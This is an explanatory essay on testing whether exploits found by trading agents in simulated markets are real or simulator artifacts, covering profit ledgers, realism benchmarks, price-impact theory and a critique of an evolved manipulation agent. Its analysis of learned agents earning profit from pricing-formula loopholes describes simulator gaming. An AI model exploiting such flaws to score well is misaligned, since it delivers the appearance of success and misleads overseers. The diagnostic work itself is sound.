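A profit ledger records who lost the money that a trader gained on a round trip. *ABIDES* (2019), which describes the simulator that Balch and colleagues used, notes that a simulation can identify the agent behind each order, information that is lost in real order flow. A complete ledger is therefore much easier to build in a simulator than in a real market.

Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at an average of €10.05 from market makers, traders who continually offer to buy and sell. The rising price attracts trend followers, who buy the shares from the agent at an average of €10.20. The price then returns to €10.00.

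| Participant | Change in shares | Change in cash | Gain or loss at €10.00 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0 | +€150 | +€150 |
| Market makers | −1,000 | +€10,050 | +€50 |
| Trend followers | +1,000 | −€10,200 | −€200 |
| Total | 0 | €0 | €0 |

The trend followers' losses covered the agent's whole profit and the market makers' gain. Trading of this kind is a zero-sum game, and Harris (2015) describes investing the same way in *Trading and Electronic Markets*. Fees do not change this if the ledger includes the exchange.

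In a busier market, many of these people would have traded anyway, so the analyst should compare each account with its paired run. Let C be a participant's final cash and q their final number of shares, with the subscript 0 for the run without the exploit and 1 for the run with it. If v is the value of a share, the loss that the exploit caused participant i is

Lᵢ = (Cᵢ,₀ + v qᵢ,₀) − (Cᵢ,₁ + v qᵢ,₁).

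If the agent ends both runs with no shares, everyone else's losses add up to its profit for any value of v. But v affects how that total is divided among people, so several values are worth trying.

Some simulated markets have no counterparties, only a formula that sets the price after each order. Suppose an agent in such a market can buy 100 shares in small pieces for €1,050 and sell them in one block for €1,090. The agent gains €40, but nobody loses it. The programmer can expose this gap by adding an account that takes the other side of every trade. The account's losses equal the money the formula has created.

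Identifying who loses money to the exploit does not show that it would work in a real market if the simulator forces that participant to trade. For example, a simulated market maker might have to keep offering the price its formula gives, however much it has already lost. The analyst can rerun the exploit and let the market maker refuse trades or change its prices. If the exploit then stops working, its profit came from a pricing rule that no trader would have followed by choice. Some real traders do have to accept poor prices, such as an index fund that must buy a stock that joins the index, so the analyst should also check whether the simulated obligation resembles a real one.

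### What a rerun cannot show

Researchers often test a result by changing the learner, for example by using new seeds, a different reward or another neural network. Such checks, including the robustness checks of Zhou, Chen and Wei, can show that an exploit does not depend on one lucky training run, but not that the simulator is accurate. LingBot-VA, HyVLA and a scripted demonstration given the exact position of every object, for instance, all ran into the same false ejections.

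Changing the simulator is more informative. Galán and colleagues distinguish a model's core assumptions, which matter to its purpose, from accessory assumptions, which are only there to make the program run. They recommend changing the accessory ones, such as the order in which agents act, and even running the code on a different computer. If an exploit disappears when the simulated traders act in a different order, it probably depends on a detail that wasn't meant to represent reality. An exploit that survives these changes may still depend on a wrong core assumption.

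Mathematical analysis can find errors that are hard to see in reruns. Galán and colleagues cite the Artificial Stock Market, a well-known model in which simulated traders learn. The economist Norman Ehrentreich proved that the operator that randomly alters the traders' rules introduced an upward bias.

Changing one component at a time can also miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. Suppose either a faulty price formula or a crowd of trend followers is enough to make an exploit profitable. The exploit will still work if the analyst only repairs the formula or only removes the trend followers. The analyst has to change both to see that each one matters. Testing every pair soon requires many runs, since 20 components form 190 pairs.

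Changing one component can stop an exploit even if that component is accurate. Removing traders who watch the order book would stop spoofing, for example, but many real traders do watch it. In the can task, reducing the distance at which PhysX starts to check for contacts removed the artifact from 33 of 37 episodes, although that distance was not the fault. Zhou and colleagues identified the faulty threshold by measuring the gap between the can and the basket independently of the engine's contact report. For a market, the independent measurement has to come from data on how real prices and traders respond.

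## Check whether the simulated market looks and reacts like a real one

Records of past prices and orders are the easiest real data to obtain, and an analyst can compare them with data from a simulated market in which nobody is running the exploit. But an exploit depends on how the market reacts to the agent's own orders, and a simulated market can closely match past records without reacting realistically. Its reactions therefore need a separate test.

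### Eleven regularities in real prices

Very different markets share certain statistical patterns, which economists call stylized facts. *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) gives the standard list of eleven. All of them concern returns, which are relative price changes over an interval such as a minute or a day. Cont argued that a model must satisfy all eleven to represent returns accurately.

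*Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the list still holds, using the trades in the 30 Dow Jones index stocks on 103 days between October 2018 and March 2019. "Volatility" in the table means the size of price movements, up or down.

| Stylized fact | Meaning | Found in the Dow stocks? |
|---|---|---|
| No linear autocorrelation | Beyond about 20 minutes, past returns do not help to predict later ones | Yes |
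| Heavy tails | Extreme returns are far more common than under a normal distribution | Yes |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | Prices make larger falls than rises | No |
| Aggregational Gaussianity | Returns over longer intervals look more like a normal distribution | Yes |
| Intermittency | Large movements come in irregular bursts | Yes |
| Volatility clustering | Large movements tend to follow large movements | Yes |
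| Conditional heavy tails | Some extreme returns remain after a correction for clustering | Yes |
| Slow decay | The correlation between the sizes of returns fades slowly | Yes |
| Leverage effect | Volatility tends to be higher after prices fall | No |
| Volume and volatility | People trade more when prices move more | Yes, per minute but not per trade |
| Asymmetry in timescales | Volatility over long intervals predicts volatility over short ones better than the reverse | No |

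The three failures matter to anyone who uses the list as a test. A simulator of a single US stock may lack the leverage effect and still be accurate, because the real stock may lack it too. It is safer to compare the simulator with data from the market it imitates than with the published list.

### Computing two of the facts

Suppose a simulated stock has these twelve one-minute returns, in hundredths of a percent:

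+1, −1, +1, +1, +5, −5, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1

The usual measure of heavy tails is excess kurtosis. It is zero for a normal distribution and positive when extreme values are more common:

K = (average of (r − r̄)⁴) / σ⁴ − 3,

where r̄ is the average return and σ² the variance. Here the average return is zero. The variance is (10 × 1 + 2 × 25)/12 = 5, and the average fourth power is (10 × 1 + 2 × 625)/12 = 105. So K = 105/25 − 3 = 1.2. The tails are heavier than normal but far lighter than in the Dow stocks, where Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found values from 10 to more than 1,000 for one-minute returns.

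To measure volatility clustering, we drop the signs and calculate the correlation between the size of each return and the size of the next. The sizes are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the correlation across the eleven neighboring pairs is 0.39. If we move the two fives apart, the correlation falls to −0.22, but the kurtosis is still 1.2. A simulator can therefore produce the right number of large movements without clustering them correctly. To test for linear autocorrelation, we do the same calculation but keep the signs.

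Twelve returns are far too few for a real test, because chance alone could produce either correlation. To see how much correlation chance produces in a sample of realistic length, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues compared the stocks with 100 artificial price histories they generated from independent, normally distributed returns.

### Measures of the order book

Two markets with similar prices can have very different order books, and many exploits work through the order book. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) collects measures of the book from earlier studies, including the number of shares on offer at the best prices, the number of orders in a fixed period, the time between orders, and how far from the best price traders place new ones. Many order-book measures follow a power law. For example, the frequency of limit orders of size x falls roughly as x⁻², so orders twice as large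 are about a quarter as common. The time until someone cancels or fills an order also follows a power law.

Other measures track how the market changes over the trading day. In most stock markets, trading is heavy in the morning, quiet around midday and heavy again before the close. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, tends to be narrower when more people are trading.

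Vyetrenko and colleagues also include a simple measure of price impact. For each short interval with B shares bought and S shares sold, they compute the imbalance

P = |B − S| / (B + S).

If traders buy 700 shares and sell 300, the imbalance is 0.4. The analyst groups intervals with similar imbalances and fits a curve to their average price changes.

They tried some of these measures on two versions of ABIDES, the market simulator that Balch and colleagues used for their paired runs. One version had 100 traders, all of them "zero-intelligence" traders, who have a rough idea of the share's value but choose their orders without looking at the order book. The other had 50 zero-intelligence traders, one market maker, 24 trend followers and 25 traders who use recent orders to estimate which prices others will accept.

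Both versions produced heavy tails, and in both the correlation between squared returns faded over time, as it does in historical data. Both also showed linear autocorrelation in returns, which historical data doesn't. The mixed version was closer to real data overall, but its activity was lowest at the open and the close, when real markets are busiest.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) argues that reproducing heavy tails and volatility clustering is weak evidence that a model's mechanism operates in a real market. Several families of models can produce both, including those with rational investors and suitable random noise, zero-intelligence traders, or traders who switch between strategies.

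The same problem arises within a single model, where different settings can fit the same data. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (Bai, Balch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a queue. If customers arrive and are served at random, their average time in the shop depends only on the service rate minus the arrival rate. A shop that can serve 12 customers an hour and receives 10 keeps them for half an hour on average. So does a shop that can serve 22 and receives 20. You can't tell the two shops apart from data on how long customers stay, but if both worked 10% faster, the average stay would fall to about 19 minutes in the first and 14 in the second.

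An exploit changes the market, so it may work in one simulator and fail in another even if both fit the same historical records. *Towards Calibrating Financial Market Simulators with High-frequency Data* (2025) reports that simulators are hard to fit to detailed trading data because different settings can be equally far from the historical record.

Bai and colleagues suggest that analysts stop looking for the single best setting and keep every setting that the data cannot rule out. They call this the eligibility set:

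E = {θ : d(P_θ, data) ≤ η},

where θ is a setting, P_θ is the distribution of the output it produces, d is a measure of distance and η is the largest distance that chance could plausibly explain.

They tested the idea on ABIDES, using one configuration as a stand-in for the real market so that the right answer was known. They compared 17 candidates with it: the true configuration, four close to it and twelve that differed more. For each, they simulated half an hour of trading 100,000 times. Neural networks reduced each price history to a set of features, and the strictest test compared the whole distribution of every feature. It rejected all but three candidates: the true configuration and two of the four close to it. Those two each passed under only one of the five ways of extracting features. Tests that compared only the averages of the features did worse, with some accepting many wrong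 candidates and others rejecting the true one.

One of the twelve more distant candidates came close to the true market on both the distribution of returns and their autocorrelation. Only its volatility clustering was clearly different, so an analyst who had checked just the first two properties would have accepted the wrong market.

The strict test worked well here, but no real market offers 100,000 repetitions of the same half-hour. With less data, more settings stay eligible. The method also assumes that one of the available settings is true, which is doubtful for a real market.

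It is useful to run an exploit under every eligible setting and report the lowest and highest profit. If it makes money under all of them, uncertainty about the settings does not affect the conclusion that it is profitable. If it makes money under only some, the analyst can look for the setting that determines the result and try to measure it directly.

A realism test also applies only to the specific program tested. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) reports an attempt to rebuild a market model from its published description. The rebuilt model reproduced most of the original's qualitative patterns, but its numbers did not match the original's in any setting with communication delays.

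### How far a test should move the odds

Suppose we initially think a simulator has a 50% chance of being sound, meaning that it correctly reproduces the market response the exploit depends on. It then passes a general realism test that 90% of sound simulators and 80% of unsound ones would pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the odds that it is sound rise from 1 to 1.125, and the probability rises from 50% to 53%.

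Ten independent tests of this kind would raise it to 76%, but tests of stylized facts are not fully independent. For instance, a simulator that reproduces heavy tails and volatility clustering will usually pass a test for intermittency too, because intermittency largely follows from those two.

Failing the general test is more informative than passing it. Only 10% of sound simulators fail, compared with 20% of unsound ones, so a failure lowers the probability that the simulator is sound from 50% to 33%. If 90% of sound simulators but only 20% of unsound ones pass a test of something the exploit relies on, a pass raises that probability from 50% to 82%, and a failure lowers it to 11%. These percentages are invented, but they show why choosing tests with the exploit in mind is better than accumulating passes on general tests.

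Returns in the two ABIDES versions had the wrong autocorrelation, so an agent might make money there by using past prices to forecast later ones, and an observer could mistake this for manipulation. The reversed trading day matters for an exploit that pushes the price just before the close. Fewer traders are active then in the simulation than in reality, so the price may be too easy to move. Neither fault matters much for an exploit that trades at midday and does not use past prices.

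Realism tests are still useful for building better simulators. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated market with several linked exchanges, message delays and detailed trading rules. Adding a trader that learns brought the market's data closer to the stylized facts. So improving a simulator's mechanisms can make its data more realistic, though a close match does not prove that the mechanisms are right.

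### Simulators that learn from order messages

Some newer simulators are neural networks rather than collections of programmed traders. They learn from records of real orders to predict the next message to the exchange, much as a language model predicts the next word. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) compares their output with real data, using measures such as the spread, the number of shares on offer and the time before traders cancel an order.

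One of their scores is half the sum of the absolute differences between two histograms. For example, if the spread is always one or two cents, and it is one cent 70% of the time in the real market but 60% of the time in the simulated one, the histograms differ by 0.1 at each value and the score is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The score ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

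They also trained a second neural network, a discriminator, to distinguish real order books from generated ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, it scored 0.83 against the best model for Alphabet's stock and about 1 against an older statistical model. It could therefore often tell even the best model's order books from real ones. Every model's errors grew as the simulation ran longer.

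LOB-Bench includes a limited test of price response. It measures how the price moves, on average, up to 200 steps after an event such as a market order. The best model mostly reproduced the average movements in real Alphabet data. But the model generates the events in this test as part of its own order stream. A price may rise after a purchase because of the purchase, or because the buyer reacted to the same news as everyone else. An agent's manipulative order comes from outside that stream and has no news behind it, so the price may respond differently.

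### Injecting an order and watching the response

A replay of recorded orders, as in a backtest, looks exactly like the real market but cannot react to new orders. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore places orders in a simulated market and measures what follows. It tests five neural networks, each on the same five US stocks, in three phases.

In the first phase, the model runs without outside orders. In real markets, buy orders tend to follow buy orders. If other traders did not absorb this pressure, prices would keep trending and anyone could profit by following the trend. The researchers check whether the simulated market has a realistic balance between persistent orders and nearly random prices. All five models failed this phase. For example, their prices for the chipmaker AMD's stock drifted by 9 to 251 ticks per run, where a tick is the smallest possible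 price step.

The second phase injects a metaorder, which is a large order that a trader executes in many small pieces. It consists of 100 market orders of typical size, spaced so that they make up 10% of the market orders during that time. The researchers run the test once with purchases and once with sales, and compute the impact as

I = ½(I_buy − I_sell).

If the price rises 12 ticks in the buying run and falls 8 in the selling run, the impact is 10 ticks. The other 2 ticks of the rise are drift, which the formula removes.

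Part of the impact is mechanical, because a purchase uses up the cheapest offers. To separate this from the reaction of the simulated traders, the researchers repeat each run with a blind control. The orders still trade in the simulated exchange, but the neural network receives no information about them. The comparison shows that the models had learned to react to orders, although nobody had trained them to do so. In all 25 combinations, the peak impact was at least three times as large when the network received information about the orders as in the blind control, and in 16 it was more than ten times as large.

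However, the reaction was unrealistic. In real markets, impact grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so doubling the order multiplies the impact by about 1.4. Nigmatulin and colleagues fitted the formula I = a·q^δ, where q is the amount traded so far as a share of daily volume. The square-root rule means δ = 0.5, but the models' exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21. At 1.21, doubling the order multiplies the impact by 2.3. The impact was also too large, at 4 to 17 times what a real metaorder would cause on AMD, and the excess was greatest on the one stock that was not in the training data.

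The measuring method seems sound. It detected no impact in the replay of recorded orders, and it produced no false positives in 500 trials on data without any impact.

In the third phase, the agent places ten orders and then stops. After a real metaorder, the price reverses about a third of its movement within one or two times the order's duration, and about half within ten times. None of the models showed a credible decline. On AMD, four of the five ended above the level they had reached when the orders stopped. The fifth ended lower, but its price was already drifting down without any orders.

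The researchers tentatively attribute the failure to short memory. The AMD test spans about 40,000 messages, but three of the networks use only the last 500 and two use the last 4,000. A model may need to retain the price from before the metaorder began to reproduce the price's return. The two networks with longer memory also failed, but the explanation remains untested because 4,000 messages is far less than a whole metaorder.

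These errors can make an exploit look cheaper or more expensive than it would be in a real market. Suppose an agent holds a contract that pays out if a share closes above €50, and it buys shares to push the price there. The scheme would look too cheap in these simulators, because each purchase moves the price too far and the price stays up. A scheme that has to buy many shares at a low price would look too expensive.

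A simulated market that looks more like the real one is not guaranteed to react more like it. For Alphabet's stock, the models that resembled real data more closely also tended to have more realistic impact exponents, but for Microsoft's stock, they tended to have less realistic ones.

### Adding the reaction to a simulator

If a simulator lacks a realistic reaction, its developers can program one. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) did this with a queue-reactive model, in which the chance of each new order, cancellation or trade depends on the current state of the order book. They described that state by the spread and the balance between buy and sell orders at the best prices, and estimated the probabilities from two years of data on four US stocks.

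The basic model reproduced the real market's mix of orders, cancellations and trades, its average volatility over five minutes, and most of its distribution of five-minute returns, although extreme returns were too rare. But an order's impact on the price grew in proportion to the order's size, and the price did not come back afterwards. The model reacts only to the current order book, so it has no record of who has been buying.

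Noble and colleagues added such a record. It is a running total of recent trades,

φ(t) = Σ G(t − tₖ) · εₖ · √Vₖ, with G(t) = (1 + t/50)^(−3/2),

where Vₖ is the size of trade k, εₖ is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and time is in seconds. When φ is positive, the simulator multiplies the chance of a sale by e^(mφ), with m = 0.036. When φ is negative, it makes purchases more likely in the same way.

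For example, five quick purchases of four units each give φ = 5 × √4 = 10. This multiplies the chance of a sale by e^0.36, an increase of about 43%. After 50 seconds, φ has fallen to about 3.5 and the increase to about 14%. The extra sales slow the price rise while the agent is buying and push the price partway back afterwards. The impact curve, averaged over 500,000 simulated metaorders, flattened as the order grew, and part of the impact faded once the order ended.

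This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose m to fit a theoretical curve with that shape. When they separately estimated the feedback rule from recorded trades, it had a similar form, but the effect of past trades faded more slowly over the first few minutes. The similarity supports the general idea, but it does not show that a real metaorder would move the price by the simulated amount. Anyone testing an exploit in this simulator should try both versions of the rule and a range of values for m.

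The feedback can also hide an exploit. It only makes trades in the opposite direction more likely, so the simulated market has no one who buys because others have been buying. A scheme that depends on trend followers would fail there even if it worked in a real market.

Noble and colleagues also measured how ignoring the agent's own effect changes simulated profit. They ran a fast trading strategy twice, once with its trades included in φ and once without. In both cases, profit grew as the strategy's position limit increased, but it leveled off earlier and at a lower level when the agent's trades were included. Leaving them out therefore overstates profit, especially for strategies that build up large positions.

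A simulated market should also match how quickly real traders react. In the recorded data, many events came about 29 millionths of a second after the previous one, roughly the time a fast trader needs to see a change and respond. About a quarter of events came even sooner, often because several traders were racing to act on the same signal. The basic queue-reactive model spaces events too evenly and doesn't reproduce these races, so an agent gets the trades it wants more often than it would in reality.

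### Which checks to demand

The right checks depend on how the exploit makes its money.

| What the exploit does | Resemblance to check | Reaction to check |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the price with its own trades | Order sizes and shares on offer at the best prices | How impact grows with order size, how large it is and how much of it fades |
| Places orders it intends to cancel | Order lifetimes, and the state of the book just before trades | Whether others trade differently after the agent adds and cancels orders |
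| Sets off a crash | Heavy tails and volatility clustering | How quickly new offers arrive after a large sale |
| Trades on patterns in past prices | No linear autocorrelation | Whether the pattern survives the agent's own trading |
| Acts faster than others | Time between orders | How often rivals get there first |
| Trades at the open or close | Activity over the trading day | Impact at that time of day |

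For the first kind of exploit, the reaction test should come before any general realism score and should include a blind control. A simulator that fails this test may still be useful for the other kinds of exploit. For instance, an exploit that places a single small order and finishes within a second depends little on whether the order's effect on the price fades over the next hour.

The test orders should also match the exploit's size and pace. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested one order size at one trading rate, and the broker records they cite cover metaorders that made up 3% to 40% of trading while they ran. Those metaorders came from investors trying to keep their price impact small. The records may be a poor guide to how the market would respond to an exploit that trades much more aggressively to move the price.

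## Check whether the price-impact rule creates profit from nothing

A profit ledger can show that a simulated market's price formula has created money. An analyst can often find the loophole sooner by calculating whether the formula lets an agent profit from a round trip when no other trader reacts.

### A round trip that earns €45

Suppose a share costs €10.00, and the simulator fills every trade midway between the prices before and after it. An agent buys 100 shares one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by one cent. The agent pays €10.005 for the first share and €10.995 for the last, or €1,050 in total. The price is now €11.00, and the agent sells all 100 shares in a single order.

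The profit depends on how far that sale moves the price. If permanent impact grows with the square root of an order's size, an order for 100 shares moves the price √100 = 10 times as far as an order for one. The price falls by 10 cents to €10.90, the sale fills at €10.95, and the agent receives €1,095, for a profit of €45. If impact is linear, the sale moves the price down by 100 cents to €10.00, fills at €10.50, and earns the agent no profit.

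More generally, let a one-share order move the price by c and an order for n shares move it by c·n^δ. The profit from buying n shares singly and selling them together is

(c/2)(n² − n^(1+δ)).

This is zero for every n if δ = 1, and positive for n > 1 if δ < 1. If δ > 1, the agent can make money by buying all the shares at once and selling them one at a time.

Under the square-root rule, large orders move the price less per share, much like a bulk discount. The agent uses many small orders when it wants to move the price and one large order when it doesn't. The price ends at €10.90, so the agent can start again from there. It earns the same €45 if it sells borrowed shares one at a time and buys them back together. A profit that is available in both directions, as often as the agent likes and with no counterparty making a mistake, is a strong sign that the money comes from the formula.

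The rule for filling trades also matters. If the simulator fills each trade at the price just before it, the agent pays €1,049.50 for its shares and sells them for €1,100. It earns €50.50 even with linear impact, because the price of each trade leaves out that trade's own effect.

### Why permanent impact has to be linear

Huberman and Stanzl showed in 2004 that permanent impact has to be linear to rule out dynamic arbitrage. Jim Gatheral gave the best-known version of this result in 2010. In his version, an agent trades continuously at v shares per unit of time, and the price moves at a rate of k(v). If the agent pays no other trading costs, dynamic arbitrage is impossible only if k is linear. If k is nonlinear, the agent can buy at one speed and sell at another for a profit, as in the example.

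This result was hard to reconcile with measurements of real markets, which pointed to a curve close to a square root. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (Guéant, 2013) presents a model that allows such a curve without creating profit from nothing. The impact of the next share depends on how many shares the agent has already traded. The first shares of a large order move the price most. Other traders then expect the order to continue and add offers, so later shares move the price less.

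Let Q be the number of shares the agent has bought minus the number it has sold since it started. The next share moves the price by f(Q), which shrinks as Q grows. The total price change is the sum of these steps, F(Q), which can be a square-root function of Q. After a round trip Q is zero again, so the agent's trades have no lasting effect on the price.

Under this rule, the first purchase in the example raises the price by one cent, and all 100 together raise it by ten. The agent pays, on average, about 6.7 cents a share above the starting price. When it sells, the price goes back down the same curve, so the agent receives the same average price and earns nothing, whether it sells the shares together or one at a time.

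The rule works only if the simulator carries its count over from one order to the next. If the count restarts with each order, every one-share purchase again moves the price by a full cent, and the agent makes about €43. A programmer could easily introduce this fault by applying a correct curve to each order separately.

### Impact that fades

In many newer models, impact is transient. The version that Gatheral studied sets the price at time t to

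S(t) = S₀ + ∫ f(v(s)) G(t − s) ds + noise,

where the integral runs over all past times s. The function f gives the immediate effect of trading at speed v, and G, the memory, gives the part of that effect that remains later. Researchers often use power laws for both. Impact then grows with speed as v^δ and fades with elapsed time τ as τ^(−γ).

Fading makes the €45 trick harder because the effect of the early purchases wears off before the sale. Gatheral showed that an agent can still profit if δ + γ is less than 1, but did not show whether this is also possible when the sum is 1 or more.

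Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014), in *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, found that it wasn't. They used a numerical optimizer to look for the cheapest way to buy a fixed number of shares over 100 time steps. With δ = 0.55 and γ = 0.45, the best plan had an expected cost of −0.0029 relative to the starting price, so the trader would on average be paid to buy. A smooth buying plan had an expected cost of 0.0275. The best plan sold slowly most of the time and bought in a few short bursts, which exploits the same bulk discount as the example. With finer time steps, the optimizer found negative costs for more combinations of exponents.

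Lee (2026), in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, settled the question in September 2026. The answer depends on whether the model applies the curve before or after the memory:

- **Before:** price change = ∫ G(t − s) f(v(s)) ds
- **After:** price change = h(∫ G(t − s) v(s) ds)

The first formula applies the curve f to the trading speed at each moment and then adds up the faded results. The second adds up the faded trades and then applies a curve h to the total. Lee proves that, with power-law memory and no trading costs, the first formula allows dynamic arbitrage for every γ between 0 and 1 unless f is linear. The second formula never allows dynamic arbitrage when h is a square root.

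For example, suppose an agent buys one share a minute for four minutes and sells four shares in the fifth, ending with the holdings it started with. If the model takes the square root of each minute's volume before adding up the effects, the purchases push the price up by 4 × √1 = 4 units and the sale pushes it down by √4 = 2. The price has risen by two units, less whatever has faded. An agent that holds a few extra shares can repeat a faster version of this cycle and then sell those shares at the higher price. The cost of the cycles shrinks toward zero as they get faster.

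If the model adds up the trades before taking the square root, the four purchases and the sale almost cancel. The trades cancel more completely in faster cycles, so the price hardly moves. When impact doesn't fade at all, this formula is the same as Guéant's.

A simple test can miss the loophole. When both exponents are 0.5, no plan with one stretch of buying and one stretch of selling makes money. Lee gives a profitable plan with 129 stretches, in which the agent sells steadily except for 64 short bursts of buying, each about 52 times as fast as the selling. An analyst who tries only slow purchases followed by a fast sale would therefore wrongly pass this model.

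The order-book simulator of Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi also takes the square root of each past trade size before adding them up. Lee's theorem does not apply to it directly, because the total changes the chance of new orders and not the price itself. But the similarity is a good reason to run the five-minute cycle in this simulator.

### Which trading costs close the loophole

These theorems leave out the costs that real traders pay, such as the spread, which costs the same for every share. Suppose the agent in the first example pays 25 cents a share on each trade. It trades 200 shares in all, so it pays €50 and loses €5 overall.

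The agent can get around this by trading more. If it buys four shares at a time, each purchase raises the price by two cents, and it ends up with 400 shares. It now makes €360 before costs and pays €200 for the spread. The spread therefore makes the exploit unprofitable only below a certain trade size.

Another cost grows with the square of trading speed, because someone who trades faster has to accept worse offers. Lee shows that this cost cannot close the loophole alone either. With a square-root rule, multiplying every trade in a round trip by the same number has these effects:

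| Size of every trade | Profit before costs | Spread cost | Cost of trading fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times smaller | 1,000 times smaller | 100 times smaller | 10,000 times smaller |
| 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 100 times larger | 10,000 times larger |

An agent that faces only the cost of speed can make its trades so small that this cost hardly matters, while one that faces only the spread can get around it with very large trades. Charging both costs can stop both tactics if the costs are high enough. A wide enough spread can also work alone if the simulator limits how fast anyone may trade.

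Curato and colleagues tried both kinds of repair on the model in which buying had a negative cost. They first added a spread that cost a tenth as much as the impact of a steady buying plan. The lowest cost the optimizer found was then positive, at 0.0059. They then removed the spread and made impact rise more steeply at high trading speeds. With a weak version of this change, the lowest cost was still negative, at −0.0025, but a stronger version raised it to 0.017.

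In real markets, the spread can block such a profit. Schneider and Lillo (2017), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, studied Italian government bonds, where trading one bond also moves the price of others. In their model, dynamic arbitrage is possible unless trading bond A moves bond B's price exactly as much as trading B moves A's. They found pairs of bonds that clearly broke this condition, but a simple strategy for exploiting them was not profitable after accounting for the spread.

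An analyst should therefore test an exploit with the spread and other trading costs of the real market. If the exploit works only when trading is free, it is an artifact of the simulation. If it works only above a certain trade size, it is at most a conditional vulnerability, and the analyst should check whether anyone could trade that much with the price impact the simulation assumes.

### What the square-root law describes

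Good evidence supports the square-root law in real markets, but the law describes whole metaorders, not their individual pieces. In *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) completely surveyed the Tokyo market using data from the exchange's owner and concluded that the law holds strictly across stocks. Maitrier, Loeper, Kanazawa and Bouchaud (2026) proposed a mechanical explanation for it.

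A simulator that applies a square root to each piece of a metaorder does not follow this law. Suppose an agent splits an order for Q shares into N equal pieces. If each piece has a permanent square-root impact, the total is

N × √(Q/N) = √(N × Q).

Splitting the order into 100 pieces therefore makes its impact ten times as large. In the first example, 100 shares move the price by €1.00 when the agent buys them one at a time, but by €0.10 when it sells them together. Under the square-root law, the total impact depends on the size of the whole order, not on the number of pieces.

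So evidence for the law does not support an exploit that relies on applying a square root to each order. The law also does not describe what happens when someone buys shares and then quickly sells them, as a round trip requires.

### Testing a simulator's rule

The analyst can first find the line of code that turns trades into price changes and check whether it applies a curve to single orders, a day's orders or a running total. The analyst can then turn off the other traders and random price movements and run a few scripted round trips, such as many small purchases followed by one large sale, one large purchase followed by many small sales, and rapid cycles like the one above. If any of these makes money after realistic costs, the rule creates profit from nothing.

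That doesn't prove the exploit uses the loophole. To find out, the analyst can replace the rule with a safe one, such as a linear rule or a square root applied after the memory, and search again. For orders of the exploit's usual size, the new rule should move the price about as much as the old one. Otherwise, an exploit might disappear because the impact became weaker or stronger, rather than because the shape of the curve changed.

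If the search still finds the exploit, its profit probably comes from somewhere else, such as the behavior of the simulated traders. Simulators that match orders in an order book have no price-impact formula to inspect, but the scripted round trips work there too.

### An agent that manipulates in cycles

Zhou, Chen and Wei argue that the trading cycle their evolutionary search found requires square-root impact. Their market has one stock, one large agent and 20,000 small traders who tend to buy when the price has risen over the previous five days. The agent is a small neural network that decides each day how much to buy and sell. It starts with cash worth a quarter of the freely traded shares. The search ran for 800 generations, with 40 candidate networks in each.

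Over 2,000 simulated trading days, the trained agent completed 8 to 11 cycles. Its mean return was 37.7% across 20 runs with different random numbers, all of them profitable. The best agent made 51%. In a typical cycle of about 222 days, the agent bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, sold for about 130 days and then waited for about 28.

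The agent did not have to sell all its shares by the end, but its gain didn't come from overvaluing the unsold ones. Its profit from completed sales averaged about 44%, which is higher than its total return.

Zhou, Chen and Wei ran many robustness checks. They tested the trained agent after removing, one at a time, the price impact of its simultaneous buying and selling, the daily limits on price changes, and a rule that weakens herding while the agent sells. The mean return changed by at most three percentage points. They also trained new agents with a simpler network, with less capital and with herding strengths from 2 to 12, and all of these agents made money. The original training included a bonus for completing cycles, but an agent trained without it still completed 6 to 11 cycles.

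All of these checks kept the square-root rule. Zhou, Chen and Wei don't report training an agent under linear impact, which would be the most direct test of their claim. Their evidence comes from a simplified set of equations for the price and the agent's holdings. In these equations, a lasting cycle appears once the agent has enough capital and disappears when a linear rule replaces the square-root rule.

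This comparison may reflect the strength of the rule more than its shape. Their condition for a cycle to start depends on the price rule only through its slope near zero net demand, where their linear rule is less steep than their square root. A steeper linear rule would meet the same condition, so the equations do not seem to require a square root. Zhou, Chen and Wei also cite research by Bucci and colleagues in which real impact changes from linear to square-root as orders grow. The square root is therefore least realistic at the small net demand where the condition applies.

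The paper also contradicts itself about linear impact. Zhou, Chen and Wei write in the abstract and the discussion that linear impact always keeps the market stable when only the small traders are present, but in their stability analysis they write that it makes the same market unstable at moderate levels of herding. Simulating the small traders alone under linear impact could show which statement is right.

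The simplified equations still produce a cycle without any small traders, with price swings of 2.17% compared with 2.27% when small traders are present. But no trained agent faced a market without herding, and a price cycle is not necessarily profitable. Zhou, Chen and Wei note that agents can also make money when they have too little capital to sustain a cycle.

Even so, the small traders may contribute little to the agent's profit. At the herding level used in training, the agent's largest daily demand was about 140 times the herd's, so the herd could have taken the other side of less than 1% of such an order. The simulator appears to supply the shares and cash for the rest at the formula's price. Profits also stayed between about 41% and 53% across the whole range of herding strengths. Both facts suggest that most of the money came from the pricing rules, and a profit ledger could confirm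 this.

Theory also suggests that the rule can create profit from nothing. The simulator applies a square root to each day's net demand, and the price then moves back toward a base value by about 1% of the gap each day. This resembles a model with nonlinear price impact that decays exponentially, which Gatheral showed to allow dynamic arbitrage. The match is only approximate, because the theorem assumes continuous trading and the simulated market trades once a day.

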